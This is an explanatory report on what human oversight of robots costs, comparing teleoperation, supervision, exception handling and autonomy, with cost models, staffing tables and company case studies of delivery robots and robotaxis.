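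The United States has no equivalent federal standard for workplace robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious known hazards, and many follow industry standards for protective stops and safe distances. Neither requires robot supervisors to hold a licence or caps the number of robots each person can supervise.

Some American states have separate laws for delivery robots on pavements. Under a 2019 Texas law, a company may operate them only if someone working for it can monitor or control them. Nobody has to watch each robot continuously, so the law allows exception handling.

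## What oversight costs and how companies choose

Where the law lets a company choose its form of oversight, the choice depends largely on cost. Operators' wages are the most visible part, but the company also loses revenue while a robot waits for help. One serious mistake can cost more than a year of supervision, and a company that wants fewer operators must first pay engineers to improve the robot.

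### The cost of a robot-hour

For one robot working for one hour, oversight costs roughly:

**Cost = *w* ÷ *n* + *m* × *v* + *e* × *c* + *D* ÷ *T***

- ***w* ÷ *n*** is operator labour: the hourly cost of an operator divided by the number of robots each one serves.
- ***m* × *v*** is lost output: the minutes the robot spends waiting for an operator, times the cost of each minute.
- ***e* × *c*** is expected harm: the number of harmful errors per hour that oversight fails to prevent, times the average cost of each.
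- ***D* ÷ *T*** is development: the money spent on making the robot need fewer people, divided by the hours the fleet works before the technology is out of date.

If an operator costs $30 an hour, labour alone gives a clear ranking.

| Form of oversight | Robots per operator | Labour per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one teleoperation | 1 | $30.00 |
| Continuous supervision of three robots | 3 | $10.00 |
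| Exception handling | 20 | $1.50 |
| Full autonomy | No operators | $0 |

The figure for exception handling assumes that each robot needs help 3% of the time and that operators are busy 60% of the time. One operator can then serve 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 20 robots. Leaving operators free for the other 40% of the time keeps the queue of requests short.

Teleoperation can cost less than this if robots stand idle between jobs. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled a pool of remote drivers who switch to another truck between trips. With 0.6 remote drivers per truck and equal wages, labour cost 40% less than with a driver in every truck. In the example above, labour would cost $18 per truck-hour.

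Lower wages can change the ranking too. *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* (Chowdhury, 2025) mentions workers in the Philippines who operated robots in a Japanese shop. If an overseas operator cost $6 an hour, one-to-one teleoperation would be cheaper per robot than paying someone $30 an hour to watch three.

### When the ranking changes

A robot that needs help 3% of the time might make 2.7 requests an hour, each lasting 40 seconds. If requests wait ten seconds on average, the robot loses 27 seconds an hour. Even if someone watching three robots would always respond at once, exception handling stays cheaper unless each minute of waiting costs more than about $19, which would cancel its $8.50-an-hour advantage. A delivery robot waiting on a pavement is unlikely to cost that much, but a robot arm could if it held up a production line making $1,200 worth of goods an hour.

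If requests wait two minutes on average, the advantage disappears once each wait costs $3.15. One $20 refund for every six waits would exceed that. Coco Robotics, whose pavement robots deliver restaurant meals, is also concerned about delays. In an interview quoted in Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, the company's leaders describe an operator watching ten robots when one stalls. They say that if the stall adds five minutes to the other orders, "that's not usable".

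Errors that the robot does not recognise can change the ranking further. Suppose a robot makes one such error every 1,000 hours. Exception handling prevents none of them, a person watching three robots prevents half, and a teleoperator prevents nine in ten. With these invented rates, the choice depends partly on how much each error costs.

| Cost of each error | Exception handling | One person watching three robots | One-to-one teleoperation |
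|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | **$2.50 an hour** | $10.50 | $30.10 |
| $20,000 | $21.50 | **$20.00** | $32.00 |
| $100,000 | $101.50 | $60.00 | **$40.00** |

Continuous supervision becomes cheaper than exception handling when an error costs more than $17,000, and teleoperation becomes the cheapest option above $50,000. If the robot improves and makes only one such error every 100,000 hours, continuous supervision is cheaper than exception handling only when an error costs more than $1.7 million. That threshold rises if supervisors miss more errors once errors are rare. It would double to $3.4 million if they caught only a quarter of errors.

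Larger fleets recover development costs faster. If a company spent $20 million to move from one supervisor for every three robots to exception handling, and saved $8.50 per robot-hour, it would recover the money after about 2.4 million robot-hours. With robots working ten hours a day, that would take a fleet of 2,000 about four months and a fleet of 100 more than six years.

Removing the last operators saves much less, at most $1.50 per robot-hour, and someone must then visit any robot that cannot solve a problem by itself. At $25 each, the visits would cost more than the operators unless each robot needed a visit less than once every 17 hours. A robot in the example makes about 45 requests in that time, so it would have to solve all but one of them without help. A company with a working remote team therefore has little financial reason to close it.

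### The rest of the staff

Robots need other workers besides operators. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a cost model from the French transport ministry, also includes field workers who go out to stopped vehicles, an hour of depot work per vehicle each day, and the cost of setting up the service. It compares ten automated vehicles with ten that have drivers. In the model, remote operators earn 25% more than drivers, field workers cost 50% more than drivers, and filling any post for the whole operating day takes three people.

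For passenger cars, the automated service costs more or less than the driven one by the following amounts:

| Vehicles per remote operator | 1 vehicle per field worker | 3 per field worker | 5 per field worker | 10 per field worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +172% | +91% | +75% | +63% |
| 3 | +98% | +17% | +1% | −11% |
| 5 | +83% | +3% | −14% | −26% |
| 10 | +72% | −9% | −25% | −37% |

A company that had ten vehicles per remote operator would still pay 72% more than it would for drivers if every vehicle needed its own field worker. A published operator ratio is therefore of little use for estimating total cost without the number of field workers.

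DGITM also worked out how many people ten shuttles would need if requests for help came once an hour and one in 20 required a visit. If the company accepts that the service may stop for 10% of its operating time, two remote operators and one field worker are enough, and the service costs 10% less than with drivers. If it accepts only 0.01%, with equally reliable vehicles, it needs four remote operators and three field workers, and the service costs 28% more than with drivers. Sharing field workers with other transport services would cut the extra cost from 28% to 1%.

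These results apply better to small public transport services than to large robotaxi fleets, which can spread field workers over hundreds of cars. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) uses a cost model built from direct observation and interviews with 27 experts. It found that robotaxis cost less to operate than traditional taxis, although labour was still a significant cost. Costs rose sharply when each worker covered few vehicles, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. An earlier MIT model, described by The Drive, also found few further savings beyond about ten taxis.

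Kaplan and colleagues estimate that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%, and that a larger share of the remaining jobs would be better paid.

The jobs that remain in a driverless service differ from a taxi driver's. Taxi drivers refuel and clean their cars between trips, and a driverless service has to give that work to someone else. George Washington University's *Systems Engineering Team Reveals How Automated Vehicles Are Transforming Labor* (2023) describes two new roles in robotaxi companies, the remote assistant and the field response agent. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston later found in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026) that automating the driving led companies to regroup tasks across the whole service. Estimates that compare only drivers with remote operators leave out these changes.

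Remote staff also do more customer service as the cars improve. For *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong interviewed remote assistants at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company. Its cars now pass street-cleaning trucks without help, and one assistant spends much of her day asking passengers to fasten seat belts or close doors. In the cost equation, passenger calls take up operators' time just as vehicle requests do, so better driving software alone cannot reduce operator labour to zero.

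Wong also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that robotaxi companies now have six vehicles per remote worker and will have 26 by 2035. The labour cost per vehicle-hour depends on whether "worker" means someone on duty or someone on the payroll. At $30 an hour, it is $5 if there are six vehicles for each person on duty. If there are six for each employee on a 40-hour week, and the vehicles are in service 20 hours a day, it is only $1.43. Waymo had 70 assistants on duty in February 2026, with 43 vehicles for each. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock would require at least 294 employees on 40-hour weeks, or about ten vehicles per employee.

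Fortune (2026) puts the workforce needed to build and service robotaxis at about 190 people for every 1,000 vehicles added each year. That figure includes factory workers, so it does not show how many people an existing fleet needs. Bower (2026) argues in *Robots don't run themselves* that staffing limits the growth of robot fleets more often than the robots do, because small teams with engineers nearby cannot cover dozens of sites. His company supplies contract workers, but the French figures support his point about field staff.

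### Savings in use

Like traditional ride-hailing cars, robotaxis travel almost half their miles without a passenger, according to a study described by Streetsblog SF (2026). They spend an average of 18 minutes empty between trips, down from 28 in 2023. Removing the driver saves money by making this empty time cheaper. Eighteen minutes of a driver's time costs $9 at $30 an hour, while the same amount of remote support costs 45 cents at $1.50 an hour.

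The work hospital robots require from other staff can easily offset the savings. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, replayed 33,079 recorded delivery requests from a German university hospital in a simulation with two robots. People had to load each robot, receive its delivery and sometimes clean it. When people carried everything, 5.0% of deliveries were late. When robots took any job they could finish on time with staff free to load and receive it, they carried 12% of deliveries and saved about 205 minutes of staff time a day. But 8.3% of deliveries were then late, and total lateness, with urgent samples counted four times, nearly doubled.

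Each robot delivery saves about five minutes. At $30 an hour, that is worth $51 a day per robot, before the cost of the robot. A more cautious rule, which sent robots mainly when they were predicted to reduce lateness, used them for less than 1% of deliveries and saved only 12 minutes a day. The loading times and the share of urgent requests are assumptions, and a hospital where staff walk further could save more.

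Some of this labour is hard to see. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found workers in ordinary clothes following supposedly autonomous robots along their routes with phones and controllers, a practice it calls "staged autonomy". Shop staff also did work that the robot company did not have to pay for. A customer comparing a robot service with a courier should therefore add the cost of its own employees' time to the robot service's price.

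### Conditions that favour each form

| Condition | Form it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe and cheap | Exception handling, or full autonomy on a private site | The robot can wait for an operator or a nearby worker |
| Harm can follow within seconds | Automatic braking, with a safety monitor aboard while the software is new | A remote person may respond too late |
| Tasks vary widely | Teleoperation | Training the robot for each rare task would cost more than doing it remotely |
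| The network is poor | Full autonomy, or a person on site | Remote help may arrive late or not at all |
| The fleet is large | Exception handling | Many robots share the development cost and a pool of operators |
| The robot misses its own failures | Continuous supervision or teleoperation | The robot will not ask for help |

These conditions often conflict. A new robotaxi moves fast and may not detect its own mistakes, so it needs someone inside watching it, even though a large fleet would make exception handling cheaper. A home robot does varied chores and usually moves slowly, so teleoperation suits it if the household's connection is good.

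The robot's ability to recognise its own failures deserves the most weight, because exception handling depends on it. Before removing its supervisors, a company can test this ability by recording every intervention they make and checking whether the robot would have asked for help in time. If it would have done so in 95 of 100 cases, the company should look at what would have happened in the other five, because one collision matters much more than five slightly late meals.

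### Coco, Serve and Starship

Three pavement-delivery companies started from different positions and have moved towards fewer operators per robot.

Coco began with remote pilots in Los Angeles in 2020. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without deploying many robots. Coco would instead serve merchants immediately and use its growing fleet to train its software. It was still using remote pilots when it began delivering for DoorDash in Los Angeles and Chicago in 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*).

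In February 2026, Coco announced a robot that works without remote drivers. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that the company wanted to cut costs, serve more neighbourhoods, and deliver late at night or in bad weather, when workers are hard to find. Its growth plans suggest another reason. Coco aimed to have 10,000 robots by the end of 2026 (The Spoon, 2025), and one pilot for each at $30 an hour would cost $3 million in wages for every ten-hour day. Coco still used remote operators in March, when one chose the route of a robot that hit a Chicago bus shelter.

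Serve Robotics chose to combine human and machine control because, according to its annual report for 2025, fully autonomous robots would take substantially more time and money to develop than robots that can rely on occasional human help. The company also says that sharing supervisors between deliveries makes its robots cheaper to run than competitors' remotely operated ones, but it doesn't say how many deliveries each supervisor covers.

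The share of work that operators do gives a rough idea of what oversight costs. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, reproduces a company filing that estimated Serve's robots could navigate over 80% of their environment by themselves. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* reports that Serve aims to operate its robots remotely for less than 5% of miles. If these percentages applied to time, and operators were busy 60% of the time, each operator could handle at least three robots in the first case and at least 12 in the second. Operators would then cost up to $10 and $2.50 per robot-hour, respectively. The true cost could be higher, because operators help at crossings and obstacles, where robots spend a lot of time covering little distance.

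Operator labour is probably not Serve's only financial problem. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* (Jaimin, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that Serve averaged about 812 working robots a day and spent $12 million on deliveries in a quarter, against revenue of $3 million. That is $164 in costs and $41 in revenue per working robot each day, or a loss of about $12 an hour over a ten-hour day. Even saving $10 an hour on supervision would not close that gap. About 49% of Serve's 380 employees worked in operations at the end of 2025, and they also had to prepare, repair and retrieve robots.

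Starship learned in easier surroundings, on the American university campuses it began serving in 2018. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, says these controlled environments gave it operational experience and delivery data. In June 2026, the company announced that it would close its American campus services and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot food delivery in cities (Starship Technologies, 2026). It cited demand from retailers and a cost $3 to $4 lower per delivery than a courier's. The move suggests that Starship believes its robots now need help rarely enough for open streets, though it has not published figures that would confirm this.

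Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company's fleet of more than 3,000 robots makes over 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". If an operator had to spend 20 seconds on each crossing, the work would take about 694 hours a day and cost roughly $7 per robot per day. Avoiding that cost would help Starship reach its target of about $1 per delivery.

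According to industry interviews cited by Jaimin, a typical company has one operator for every three robots, and the most advanced have about one for every seven. If an operator costs $30 an hour, that is $10 per robot-hour at the first ratio and about $4.30 at the second. If a robot made two deliveries an hour, moving from three robots per operator to seven would save about $2.90 per delivery, close to the full cost advantage per delivery that Starship claims over couriers.

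### Removing the safety monitor

A robotaxi with a safety monitor aboard saves nothing on labour, because the company still pays someone for every hour the car works. Tesla began removing its monitors in Austin in January 2026, but the change took months. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the city's fleet appeared to be running without them. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) attributes the finding to the creator of a website that tracks Tesla's robotaxis, who based it on two weeks of data.

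Judging by the timing, running both kinds of car for seven months let Tesla gain driverless experience while limiting the harm from an unexpected fault. Tesla probably also removed the monitors to cut labour costs, and its vehicle plans depend on operating without them. Kothari notes that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-door robotaxi, has no pedals or steering wheel, so a monitor inside could not drive it in the usual way. Tesla still has remote operators, so its cars have moved to a cheaper form of oversight rather than to full autonomy.

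Chinese companies moved safety operators out of the car in smaller steps. Wong describes them moving from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and then out of the vehicle. One Pony.ai employee became a safety operator in 2021, when he might have to take over a car five or six times a day. He moved to remote assistance after the company received approval for driverless tests in late 2022. The intermediate steps gave companies evidence and public confidence but didn't reduce wage costs, since a monitor in the back seat costs as much as one at the wheel.

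### The dispute over teleoperation

Chowdhury, an analyst at ABI Research, argues that robot makers should sell teleoperation openly as a permanent feature. Their hardware is ready for customers even where their software is not, and an operator can keep a production line running or stop a home robot from burning dinner. Each intervention also provides training data. He doubts that software for general-purpose humanoids will ever handle every situation.

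Rudin, whose company trains humanoids mainly in simulation, objects that such data can grow only as fast as the workforce that produces it. A moved shelf or an unfamiliar door handle may require another demonstration. He argues that teleoperation stops being a temporary measure unless a company can show that its dependence on people is falling. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the humanoid maker Foundation, makes a similar point about labour in Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation*. He says he cannot see a company that relies only on teleoperation "scaling to large fleets".

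Chowdhury agrees with the other side that teleoperation creates value only if an operator produces more than one person would by hand. At equal wages, an operator running a single robot that works no faster than a person cannot create value this way, unless the robot keeps the operator out of danger or saves them a long journey. The two sides disagree about how quickly each operator can take on more robots.

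Coco's history supports part of each argument. Coco made more than 500,000 deliveries by 2025 using remote pilots, and Sacra's *Coco* reports that revenue per delivery already exceeded its cost before full autonomy. This is good evidence that teleoperation can support a business. But Coco then launched an autonomous robot partly to reduce costs, as critics of teleoperation would expect. Jones adds that the new robot also trains in a digital replica of the city, so data from remote pilots cannot explain all of its progress.

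The examples of Starship and Serve do not settle the matter either, because neither company publishes its operator minutes per delivery. A company could answer Rudin by publishing this figure every quarter, with separate figures for cities it has just entered. If the figure fell in established cities, teleoperation would be working as a route to autonomy. If it stayed level while the fleet grew, the company's wage bill would grow with the fleet.

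Household humanoids are the hardest case. In late 2025, Crowe wrote in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that he had yet to see a humanoid do a household chore from start to finish. NEO's $499 monthly subscription would pay for 16.6 hours of an operator's time at $30 an hour, or about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. If a household wanted two hours of chores a day, NEO would have to do almost three-quarters of the work without an operator for the subscription just to cover wages. An operator paid $6 an hour could do all of it for $360 a month, but 1X would then have only $139 left for hardware, repairs and support.
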